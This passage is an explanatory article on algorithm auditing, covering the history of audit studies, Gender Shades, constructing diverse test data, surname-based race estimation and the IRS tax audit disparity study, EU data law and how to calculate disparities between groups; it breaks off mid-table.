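# Regular algorithm auditing with diverse test data: methods, limits and who performs it

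## What an algorithm audit is and where the practice comes from

An algorithm audit is a planned test of a specific system against stated criteria, with a record of the findings. The system can be a program that ranks job applicants, a tool that scores people claiming benefits, a social media feed, a face recognition service or a large language model. The auditor runs chosen cases through it and checks whether the results differ in ways that matter. The usual concern is that the system treats some groups of people worse than others, but an audit can also test other things, such as whether a search engine ranks its owner's services above better ones.

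*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviews 341 academic papers alongside audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and consultancies. It counts an assessment as an audit only if the assessor is independent of the engineers, the target is identifiable, someone has spelled out what the system should do, and the purpose is to hold somebody to account. Much academic work on fairness does not qualify. For example, a proof that a certain type of model tends to make more mistakes on small groups may be correct and useful, but it concerns no particular product, so no company has to respond to it. A company's own team can audit a system if the team is separate enough from the people who built it.

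People often confuse audits with benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with known answers, which developers use to compare systems, usually by a single score. One face recognition system of 2014 scored 97.35 percent on a well-known collection of celebrity photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) point out in *Gender Shades* that the collection was an estimated 77.5 percent male and 83.5 percent White, and that the score was not broken down by race or gender. An auditor can use a benchmark as test data but has to check who is in it and calculate the results for each group.

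Before launch, an organisation can write an impact assessment setting out whom the system could affect, what might go wrong for them and what it plans to do about it. It can do this without running the system. A compliance check covers the requirements of a particular rule, and much of the evidence is paperwork. Under the EU AI Act, for example, high-risk systems need a conformity assessment before they go on the market. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes how the assessor examines the technical documentation and the developer's procedures for managing risk. Compliance checks and audits can overlap, since a conformity assessment can include testing and an audit can use a legal threshold as its criterion. Still, a company could hold every required document for a system that works badly for its older users, and an audit could find a serious gap of this kind even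 if it breaks no rule.

### Who does the audit, and what they can see

An internal audit is done by staff of the organisation that builds or uses the system, and an external audit by people outside that organisation, with or without its cooperation. Verma and colleagues make a similar distinction, but Birhane and colleagues classify audits by contract, which reflects who is paying. They therefore count a consultancy that a company hires to test its recruitment software as internal. As a result, the same firm can be called an internal auditor in one paper and an external auditor in another.

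Audits also differ in how much access the auditor has. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and see outputs, but cannot see the code, the training data or the weights (the numbers set during training). Fuller access adds some or all of these, and often conversations with the staff who made the design decisions. Outsiders usually have only black-box access, but an employer that buys a screening tool from a vendor may know no more about how it works internally than a journalist does.

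Black-box tests can show that a difference exists without showing what caused it. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney, a professor at Harvard, examined the ads that Google AdSense placed beside searches for 2,184 racially associated names. Ads suggesting an arrest record appeared far more often with Black-sounding names. *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives two explanations that fit these results. Google might have targeted the names deliberately, or its system might have responded to users clicking on arrest-record links more often after searching for Black names. Determining which explanation is correct requires records that only Google holds.

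Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) argue in *Auditing Algorithms* that reading an algorithm's code would often achieve little. No engineer writes a line telling the program to discriminate by race. Many engineers work on each large ranking system, and a harmful pattern may appear only when the code runs on particular data. They give the example of the discussion site Reddit, which published most of its ranking code. Expert programmers then disagreed in public about what one part of it did, and the people investigating it resorted to entering data and observing the output.

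### Why an average is not enough

Suppose a pharmacy replaces its telephone staff with a speech recognition system for repeat prescriptions. Of 1,000 callers in a week, 900 have the accent most common in the region and 100 have a different one. The system recognizes the speech of 98 percent of callers with the common accent and 60 percent of the others. In total, 942 calls succeed, and a manager who sees a 94 percent success rate has no reason to look further, even though 40 of the 100 callers with the less common accent cannot order their medicine.

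A quick spot check would probably miss this. Among 50 calls picked at random, about five would come from callers with the less common accent, and two failures in five could easily be chance. If the developers had tested the line on their colleagues, that accent might not have come up. Auditors therefore need diverse test data, which means test cases chosen to cover the groups, languages and conditions expected in real use, with enough of each to detect differences in performance.

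The gap between the two sets of callers is a disparity, a measured difference between groups in results or errors. Auditors can calculate a disparity in several ways, and their choice can change the audit's conclusion. A disparity does not by itself establish discrimination in law. Discrimination law covers protected groups, which are defined by particular traits such as race, sex, age or disability. A country's law may not include accent among these traits, but accent is often linked to ethnic origin, which is usually included.

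The pharmacy's figures also don't prove that accent is the cause, since the callers whom the line misunderstood may also have had worse phone connections. An auditor can check this with a paired test, which compares cases that are alike except for one detail signalling group membership, called the cue. Here, two speakers with different accents could read out the same prescription number over the same connection. But two speakers differ in more than their accents, and researchers spent decades on versions of this problem before anyone applied the method to software.

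### From housing testers to face analysis

Algorithm auditing grew out of audit studies. Sandvig and colleagues recount that economists in the research unit of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed these studies in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In an in-person audit study, testers of different races present themselves as otherwise similar customers, and researchers compare how each is treated. Despite the name, these studies were field experiments and had little in common with financial audits.

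Labour economists later sent matched testers to job interviews. The weaknesses of this work were well known by 2004, when Bertrand and Mullainathan reviewed it in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*. Researchers matched testers on height, dialect and hairstyle and trained them for days, yet no two people differ in race alone. The testers knew what the study was about and could produce the expected result without meaning to. The work was also so expensive that a study had to rely on a few pairs, and one badly matched pair could account for the finding.

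Sending résumés avoids most of this. Researchers in Britain had been sending fictitious applications since about 1970. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 résumés in reply to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago during 2001 and 2002. They assigned the names at random, so the same résumé could go out under a White-sounding name one week and an African-American-sounding name the next. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago what race each one suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the records but failed that check.

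Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time and those with African-American-sounding names 6.45 percent, a gap about as large as eight additional years of experience would have made. Better credentials noticeably helped applicants with White-sounding names but hardly helped the others. Most advertisements led to no callbacks. Employers favoured the White-sounding names in 111 cases and the African-American-sounding names in 46, so one employer's choice between two applicants would have proved very little. The experiment also had limits that later paired tests share: it used names as a cue for race, some employers may not have noticed the cue, and it measured callbacks rather than job offers.

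American Airlines ran SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. Its staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so they arranged for American's own flights to appear first. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues started from this case in 2014. They had little faith in disclosure, so they proposed that researchers test internet platforms the way earlier researchers had tested landlords and employers.

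A housing study estimated how common discrimination was across a city, and individual landlords were of little interest. In some countries, though, a single search engine handled up to 98 percent of queries, so auditing search there meant auditing one company, which could be expected to fight back. The proposal set out five designs, from inspecting disclosed code to using simulated accounts (accounts that researchers run to see what a platform shows a given kind of user). It favored recruiting large numbers of real people as testers, partly because automated methods risked breaking US computer misuse law.

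*Gender Shades* made the approach widely known. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial services that classified faces in photographs as male or female. They considered existing test sets too unbalanced, so they built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their range of skin tones and the number of women in their parliaments. A dermatologist assigned the final skin type labels.

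| Service, 2017 version | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The European portraits tended to be sharper, so photo quality could have explained some of this. But the South African portraits were of consistent quality and covered a wide range of skin types, and all of Microsoft's errors on them involved darker-skinned women.

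The overall error rate also depends on the mix of faces in the test data. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark of the period, darker-skinned women made up 4.4 percent of the subjects and lighter-skinned men 59.4 percent. If Microsoft's error rate for each of the four groups had stayed the same on that mix, its overall error rate would have been about 2.2 percent instead of 6.3 percent.

None of these error rates describes current systems. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions, and found that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. In June 2022 Microsoft closed gender prediction to new customers and gave existing ones a year to stop using it, according to its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*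 (2024) reported that Microsoft's service had been right about 98.22 percent of unaltered photographs, though disparities persisted.

Face recognition, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person, is a different task. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports error rates of around one in 1,000 under good conditions, but still finds worse performance on women and on Black people. The US standards institute NIST breaks down error rates for individual algorithms by age, sex and region of birth in *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025.

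### The stages of an audit

Audits vary a good deal in method, but the work tends to follow the same order.

1. Choose the system and the question. "Does this version of the screening tool reject women more often than equally qualified men?" is something a test can answer, and "is it fair?" is not. The auditor should also fix the standard at this point, before seeing any results. Birhane and colleagues note that standards range from vague statements of principle to precise thresholds such as the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that calls for scrutiny when a group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the most selected group's.
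2. Obtain access. This may mean a contract with the owner, an ordinary customer account or a set of simulated ones, and it limits which questions the auditor can hope to answer.
3. Assemble the data. The auditor collects or writes test cases, makes sure that each relevant group appears often enough, and finds or estimates which group each case belongs to.
4. Run the tests, noting the date and the version of the system.
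5. Calculate the differences between groups, and how far chance could account for them.
6. Report the findings to whoever can use them, which might be an engineering team, a regulator or the public.
7. Act. The owner may repair the system, restrict its use or withdraw it. Auditors from outside can rarely compel any of these.
8. Repeat. Updates change the system, and the people using it change too, so an old audit gradually becomes a poor guide. The name for this is drift, and it is why Stanford HAI recommends auditing continuously instead of capturing a single moment.

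## Assembling test data that covers different groups

Auditors can take test cases from records of real cases, use a curated collection, or write their own. Records show how the system has treated actual people. A curated collection lets an auditor compare several systems on the same balanced data, and cases written by the auditor can isolate the effect of a single detail. Whatever the source, labels showing which group each case belongs to are often harder to get than the cases themselves.

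### Records of real cases

An auditor checking whether a benefits office flagged disabled claimants more often than others last year has to use the office's records. These include the misspelled names, missing documents and unusual households that a person inventing cases would leave out. But they don't help in auditing a system that has not launched, and outsiders can rarely get them.

Records often hold the correct answer only for people the system selected. A tax agency learns what someone really owed after examining the return, and a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. If a fraud detector never flags a certain kind of fraud, its records will contain no confirmed cases of that kind, and a test on those records will suggest that the detector misses none. Checking some cases at random avoids this problem.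 The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) examines roughly 14,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year, almost line by line. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) pools nearly 72,000 of these examinations to measure how much tax people underreported, whether or not the agency's algorithm would have picked them.

The recorded result can also be wrong. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the IRS judges its selection of returns mainly by the share of tax audits that bring in no additional revenue, which it wants to keep low. When a taxpayer doesn't answer its letters, the agency closes the case as though it had found an error, so the records make the selection look more accurate than it is. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. The agency also plans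 future tax audits from past results, so it may end up pursuing the kinds of people who don't answer letters.

Data often lacks group labels. The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, and pymetrics, which sells tests for screening job applicants, has no race data for some candidates.

### Curated collections

The builders of a curated collection choose whom to include, so a group that is small in the population can be large in the test. Buolamwini and Gebru did this with their parliamentary portraits. For most other tasks involving images of people, developers had few collections to choose from, because researchers had usually gathered photographs from the web without asking permission. Alice Xiang, who heads AI governance at Sony, says in Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* that the shortage made even a first check for bias difficult, and some developers responded by not checking at all.

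Xiang's team built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) to fill this gap and described it in *Nature* in 2025. It contains more than 10,000 images of almost 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*. Sony paid the participants and told them about the risks before they consented. Participants reported many of their own traits, so nobody had to guess these from a photograph. The images also vary in camera, lighting and distance, according to Sony AI's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025). An auditor who finds worse results for darker-skinned people can therefore check whether poor lighting is the cause.

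These extra labels helped explain why some models were less accurate on people who use she/her pronouns. Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI* reports that the team traced this partly to greater variety in hairstyles. Gender labels alone could have exposed the gap but not its link to hairstyles. Some models also gave stereotyped answers to neutral questions about a person's occupation, describing people from certain groups as thieves or drug dealers.

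Sony compared FHIBE with 27 existing datasets and found none that fully met a standard Sony itself had written, so the ranking deserves some caution. According to Nature Asia's summary of the paper, the team found the dataset challenging and expensive to create, and that cost helps explain why others hadn't done the work.

FHIBE has fewer than 25 people per country on average, too few to draw conclusions about most countries. It also has about five images per person, and an auditor learns much less from five pictures of one woman than from pictures of five women. An airport testing its passport gates would still need images from its own cameras, showing travellers who are tired and not posing.

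### Constructed cases

Constructed cases suit paired tests because the auditor controls every detail. They need no personal data and can cover combinations of traits that rarely occur in records. They can show that a system responds to a cue, but not how many real people lose out as a result.

Writing test résumés by hand is slow. Bertrand and Mullainathan needed thousands for a single experiment, and a company that updates its screening tool every month would need to repeat the work each time. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describe a way to automate it. Their method uses several language models, called agents, that each have one task.

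1. An agent proposes the traits to vary, unless the auditor supplies a list. Agents sometimes ask whether the request is legitimate, and the program then sends a prepared reply explaining that the candidates are fictitious.
2. Another agent writes base résumés for a job, leaving out name, age, photograph, nationality, religion and disability. Some of these candidates fit the job and others clearly do not.
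3. The same agent receives each base résumé back and writes variants of it. It has to keep the skills and experience the same and add only personal details, such as a name, an age, a long commute or a disability.
4. An agent translates all the résumés into the language of the test. A further agent can list the protected traits that a reader could infer from each one.
5. The system under test ranks the résumés, and the auditor compares each variant with its own base.

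Step 2 includes unqualified candidates because a ranking tool could discriminate by adding points to every résumé with a certain kind of name. If all the test candidates were qualified, they might all stay on the shortlist, and the auditor might miss the problem. If some were unqualified, those with the favored kind of name would rise in the ranking.

The paper demonstrates the method on a ranking model typical of commercial ones, using five jobs, 100 base résumés per job and nine variants of each résumé. Of 90 checks, none failed and four needed investigation. One of these concerned the base résumés and was unrelated to bias.

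The demonstration has several problems that anyone copying the method should fix. The paper says each variant changes one trait, but its table shows that each changes two to four. The variant whose rankings moved most described an older woman with a disability, and the results can't show whether her age, sex or disability mattered. The team could have avoided this without writing more résumés. Their five traits have four, two, three, three and two possible values (the first combines sex with the origin of the name), so nine variants are exactly enough to test each alternative value separately.

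The base résumés are also not fully neutral, because the analysis classifies them as coming from a young man with a French name who lives nearby, speaks only French and has no disability. Some variants add fluency in English, which is a qualification for many jobs.

To check that the variants kept their qualifications, the program measures how much each variant's match score differs from that of its base résumé. But the audit uses the same number to measure bias. If the score falls, either the agent wrote a weaker résumé or the ranking model penalised the trait, and the check cannot show which. Professional recruiters could review a sample without knowing which résumés were variants. Yashwant and colleagues themselves recommend human review, partly because an agent may rely on stereotypes when it adds a trait.

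Another flaw is that the program ranks each variant only against other candidates with the same variant. If the model took ten points from every older woman with a disability, their ranking, and so the shortlist, would not change. Comparing scores would reveal the penalty, but comparing shortlists, including with the paper's version of the four-fifths rule, would not. Mixing base and variant résumés in one pool, as in real hiring, would solve this.

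### How many cases each group needs

When the aim is to compare two groups, equal numbers of test cases from each are a better choice than numbers that match the population. Suppose an auditor can test 1,000 cases, one group makes up 5 percent of the population, and the system makes errors on about 10 percent of cases in each group. A sample that matches the population would have 50 cases from the smaller group and 950 from the rest, and the margin of error on the difference between their error rates would be about 8.5 percentage points either way. With 500 cases from each group, the margin falls to about 3.7 points.

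Test data balanced across groups can distort the overall error rate, as in *Gender Shades*, but the auditor can correct this by weighting each group's result by its share of the population. Test data that matches the population's proportions makes sense when the audit is mainly about the overall rate, or when nobody knows in advance which groups to compare.

Auditors can use a statistical rule of thumb to estimate how many cases to collect. Each group needs about 16p(1 − p)/d² cases, where p is the typical error rate and d is the smallest gap in error rates between groups worth detecting. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of that size. With an error rate of 10 percent and a gap of 5 percentage points, each group needs 16 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.05², or 576 cases. Detecting a gap half that size takes four times as many cases.

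Testing combinations of traits quickly increases the number of cases needed. The five traits in the résumé method have 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 144 combinations, of which the demonstration used ten. At 576 cases each, covering all 144 would take almost 83,000 cases. That may be feasible for generated text but not for photographs of consenting people. If FHIBE's participants were spread evenly over 144 combinations, each combination would have about 14 people. A system that made no mistakes on 14 people could still have a true error rate of up to 19 percent.

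Ignoring combinations of traits is risky. In *Gender Shades*, error rates were highest for darker-skinned women, and separate figures for women and for darker-skinned people would have understated those rates. It is practical to decide before the test which combinations matter most and collect enough data for each. For the others, an auditor can report results by single trait and state that the combinations are untested.

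### Leaked and unrealistic cases

A test case has leaked if the system's developers trained on it, deliberately or not. The system may then do well on that case without doing well on similar ones. Public collections are especially likely to leak because anyone can download them. Suppose a face analysis system makes errors on 5 percent of lighter-skinned people and 20 percent of darker-skinned people. If half of the test photographs of darker-skinned people were in its training data and it gets all of those right, the audit will measure a 10 percent error rate for that group instead of 20, and the measured gap between the groups will shrink from 15 points to 5. Auditors can keep part of a collection private, or write new cases for each round and see whether performance drops.

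Unrealistic test cases can exaggerate a system's bias or hide it. Generated résumés are usually tidily formatted and state a disability outright, while a real applicant might only mention a gap in employment or membership of a patients' association. A tool that ignores the explicit statement could still react to the gap. The choice of cue can also change an audit's result. If a language model ranks the résumés, Yashwant and colleagues advise generating them with a model from a different family, since a model may favour its own style of writing. Auditors can check the generated résumés against a small set of real ones. If the system scores the two sets very differently, the generated résumés are a poor guide to how it treats real applicants.

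### Where group labels come from

People can say which group they belong to, as FHIBE's participants did. For traits such as ethnicity or disability, this is usually the best evidence, but some people decline to answer, and the form's categories may not fit everyone. If those who decline differ from those who answer, the missing labels can distort the audit's result.

Official records often give sex and date of birth reliably, but their data on race is less complete. North Carolina, for example, required voters to state their race when registering until 1993 and has made the question optional since. Records also reflect their creators' definitions, so a person with one Black parent and one White parent may count as Black in one dataset and as multiracial in another.

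Human annotators can label photographs, voices or names, as the dermatologist did for *Gender Shades*. Their labels record how a person appears to others, which may differ from how that person identifies. This difference doesn't matter when testing whether a system reacts to appearance, but it makes annotation a poor source of data on religion or sexual orientation. Annotators can also disagree, so auditors should have several people label the same cases and report how often they agree.

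Language models can now do this job cheaply. In the résumé method, a model reads each document and assigns the five traits. If it doesn't return a valid value, the program fills in a neutral default. These defaults can hide a disparity in any analysis by trait, since an older applicant's résumé would be counted as a young applicant's if the model failed to return a valid age.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

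Where no label exists, researchers in the United States often estimate race from surname and place of residence. The census publishes the racial breakdown of common surnames and of small areas, and Bayes' theorem combines them. With only two groups, the formula is:

P(Black | surname, area) = P(Black | surname) × P(area | Black) / [P(Black | surname) × P(area | Black) + P(White | surname) × P(area | White)]

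P(Black | surname) is the share of people with the surname who are Black. P(area | Black) is the share of the country's Black population that lives in the area, and P(area | White) is the same share for the White population.

Suppose 40 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 percent are White. One of them lives in an area that contains three times as large a share of the Black population as of the White population. Only the ratio of these shares matters, so we can use 3 and 1. The probability that this person is Black is 0.4 × 3 / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 1.2 / 1.8, or 67 percent.

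It's easy to put the area's own racial shares into the formula by mistake. If the country has five White residents for every Black one, the area in this example has three Black residents for every five White ones. Using these local shares would give 29 percent, which is too low because the surname figure already reflects the small size of the Black population and the local shares would count it again.

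Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) also uses first names. If this person's first name is twice as common among Black people as among White people, the probability that the person is Black rises to 0.4 × 3 × 2 / (0.4 × 3 × 2 + 0.6), or 80 percent.

The calculation assumes that among people of the same race, names are unrelated to where they live. This is probably not quite true, since families with more money may choose different names and live in different places. Elzayn and colleagues also consider the assumption strong and probably false, but found that the probabilities agreed fairly well with people's self-reported race.

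### How estimated race distorts a disparity

Estimated probabilities of race can be right on average and still give the wrong disparity. Suppose a tax agency audits 3 percent of Black taxpayers and 1 percent of White taxpayers, regardless of their names. In one group of 3,000 taxpayers, each has an estimated 67 percent probability of being Black, and 2,000 are Black. The agency audits 60 of these Black taxpayers and 10 of the 1,000 White taxpayers. In another group of 10,000, each has an estimated 10 percent probability of being Black, and 1,000 are Black. The agency audits 30 of these Black taxpayers and 90 of the 9,000 White taxpayers.

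An auditor knows that there were 70 tax audits in one set of taxpayers and 120 in the other, but not which taxpayers are Black. The auditor can count each person as partly Black and partly White, in proportion to the probability of each. This gives estimated audit rates of 1.96 percent for Black taxpayers and 1.31 percent for White taxpayers, a gap of 0.65 percentage points when the true gap is two points. The estimate is too small because the method splits each tax audit between both races, even though Black taxpayers in each set were more likely to be audited.

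The auditor could instead fit a straight line. The audit rate is 1.2 percent where the probability is 10 percent, and 2.33 percent where it is 67 percent. Extending the line to probabilities of 0 and 100 percent gives the correct rates, 1 percent and 3 percent. But this works only because names and addresses in this example are unrelated to tax audits except through race. In reality, Black Americans with more distinctively Black names tend to have lower incomes, and income affects the chance of a tax audit. The line is then too steep and exaggerates the gap.

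Elzayn and colleagues expressed both errors exactly. Let D be the true gap, Y whether the agency audits a taxpayer, B whether the taxpayer is Black, and b the estimated probability of being Black. In a large sample:

- weighting by probability gives D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)
- the straight line gives D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The first covariance is positive if Black taxpayers face more tax audits than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more tax audits. When both are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the linear estimate is too high, so the true value lies between them. When both are negative, the weighted estimate is too high and the linear estimate is too low. If one is positive and the other negative, both estimates err in the same direction,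 and the range between them may not contain the true value.

Researchers therefore need some cases with known race to find out which situation they are in. Without such cases, they cannot safely assume that the true disparity is at least as large as the estimate.

### The study of US tax audits

The study applied this approach to how the IRS chooses whom to audit. The team included economists from universities, the IRS and the Treasury, and had access to about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and some 780,000 tax audits. The agency's algorithms do not use race. For most returns, the team estimated race from first name, surname and neighbourhood. For the 27 percent that lacked one of these, it used the ones available. To check the direction of the errors, it matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that gave their race. Both covariances were positive for taxpayers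 as a whole.

By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24 percent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points; the upper estimate was 1.34 points. Black taxpayers were thus 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited.

| Taxpayers, 2014 | Lower estimate of the gap | Upper estimate of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.81 points | 1.34 points |
| Claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit | 1.95 points | 2.89 points |
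| Not claiming it | 0.10 points | 0.18 points |

The Earned Income Tax Credit is a payment to workers on low and moderate incomes. The IRS audits claimants more often than other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but this explains only about a fifth of the racial disparity in audit rates in the main analysis. Most of the disparity is between Black and other claimants. The gap was widest for unmarried men with dependents, at more than 4 percentage points. For people who do not claim the credit, the estimated range is less reliable, because the North Carolina data put the true gap slightly above the upper estimate.

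The team got similar results for other years and when it estimated race from neighbourhood alone. The main finding is therefore unlikely to be just a quirk of the name data, although the exact ratio remains uncertain.

Elzayn and colleagues then used the randomly selected tax audits to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. Black claimants faced more tax audits than others at every level of underreporting, so larger amounts of unpaid tax did not explain the gap. Much of the gap came from what the IRS had designed its algorithm to find. The main program looks for people who claim too much credit, often by listing a child who doesn't qualify. It gives less weight to business owners who hide so much income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and those who underreport most are disproportionately not Black. In the simulation, when the agency targeted the largest total underpayments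 instead, it audited Black claimants at lower rates than others and found more unpaid tax. Each tax audit would cost more, because checking business accounts takes longer than checking a child's address.

The first version of the study appeared in January 2023. That May, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might face tax audits at higher rates than their share of the population would suggest. He added that the agency used estimated race only to study past tax audits and would not use it to select anyone for a tax audit.

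The IRS also found causes of the disparity in its data. It checks claims about children against Social Security records, which more often lack a parent's number for Black families. It filled many of these gaps, introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and began developing two machine-learning alternatives. It also started 53 percent fewer tax audits of the earned income tax credit in fiscal year 2024 than in 2023, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. Many Black claimants therefore avoid a tax audit, but if the IRS selects the remaining cases in the same way, Black claimants will still be several times as likely as other claimants to face one.

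When TIGTA reported in May 2025, it was still unknown whether the new model selects more evenly. The IRS had run a preliminary analysis but would not release findings until most of the tax audits had closed, and it had set no target for reducing the disparity. The agency agreed to monitor the demographics of selection every year. In 2024, GAO made six recommendations, including that the IRS check its selection program for bias by demographic group. GAO lists all six as open. Some of the program's risk scores date from 2001 and differ by sex.

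The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) urged the government to collect data on taxpayers' race. This would remove the uncertainty that comes from estimating race, but an enforcement agency would then hold racial data on millions of people, and some of them might refuse to provide it. The IRS plans to keep using estimates based on names and addresses, which at least makes future figures comparable with those for 2014.

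### What EU law allows

In the European Union, an auditor needs a legal basis for holding data on which groups people belong to. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids processing special categories of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not special categories, so testing for differences by age or sex is simpler. Estimating ethnic origin from surnames is unlikely to avoid the rule, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the rule also covers information that reveals a sensitive trait indirectly.

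Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 created an exception for using sensitive data to test for bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them. Providers had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They could not pass the sensitive data to anyone else and had to delete it once they had corrected the bias. These conditions made it hard for providers to share the data with an external auditor.

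Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), and was in force by 29 July. It adds an Article 4a to the AI Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the article as a legal basis for processing sensitive data, in exceptional cases, to detect and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this as an extension of the earlier permission. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed opening that permission to providers and users of all AI systems and models, with safeguards. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the final text weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data.

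The same regulation postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The obligations for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028. Companies are therefore allowed to use sensitive data to test for bias well before the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for it.

Apart from the new exception, most data protection duties still apply to an audit. A separate proposal, also called the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR itself. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("more AI training, less data protection") that the member states agreed their position on it on 21 October 2026, but the proposal is not yet law.

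## Calculating differences between groups

After the tests have run, the auditor has a result and a group label for each case, and can use them to calculate the disparity between groups with only a few lines of arithmetic.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable result. The impact ratio divides that rate by the rate of the most selected group:

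- selection rate = people selected / people considered
- impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a screening tool passes 200 of 400 White applicants for a job and 30 of 100 Black applicants. The selection rates are 50 and 30 percent, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 warrants scrutiny.

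A low ratio can also be a matter of luck, especially in a small group, so auditors usually add a significance test. The two-sample z-test compares the gap with the amount of variation that chance alone would produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the share of all applicants who passed. In the example, p is 230/500, or 0.46, and z is about 3.6. If the tool gave both groups the same chance of passing, z would be further from zero than 1.96 only 5 percent of the time, so 1.96 is the usual cut-off.

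Each calculation is of little use without the other. If a tool passes five of ten White applicants and three of ten Black applicants, the ratio is again 0.6, but z is only 0.9. With 100,000 people in each group, selection rates of 50 and 49.5 percent give a z of 2.2 and a ratio of 0.99, a real but tiny difference.

The impact ratio also depends on which result the auditor counts. By the lower estimate in the study of US tax audits, the IRS audited 1.24 percent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent of others. If the auditor counts the favourable result, not being audited, the rates are 98.76 and 99.57 percent and the ratio is 0.99, which passes easily, even though Black taxpayers were almost three times as likely to be audited. When the harm is rare, comparing the rates of harm makes more sense.

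The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Its legal standing is now uncertain. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), called the guidelines unlawful. The office argued that making employers liable for unequal results, whatever their intentions, puts pressure on them to hire by race. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination, planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to them from its own hiring rules.

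Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the statute behind the guidelines, remains in force. The National Law Review notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still challenge a hiring practice that disproportionately excludes a group. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job. Employers therefore still have a reason to calculate these ratios, although courts may give the 0.8 threshold less weight than they used to.

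### Gaps in error rates

Selection rates take no account of who deserved to be selected. Where the auditor knows the correct answer for each case, error rates can fill this gap. For a system that flags benefit claims as possible fraud:

- false positive rate = honest claimants flagged / all honest claimants
- false negative rate = fraudulent claimants not flagged / all fraudulent claimants

The disparity is the difference between two groups' rates. The auditor can apply the same z-test to it, but n is now the number of honest or fraudulent claimants in each group, not the group's total size. An audit with 1,000 people per group may therefore have only 100 cases for calculating one group's false negative rate.

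Two groups can have equal error rates and still fare differently. In this invented example, fraud is twice as common in group A as in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claimants | 200 | 100 |
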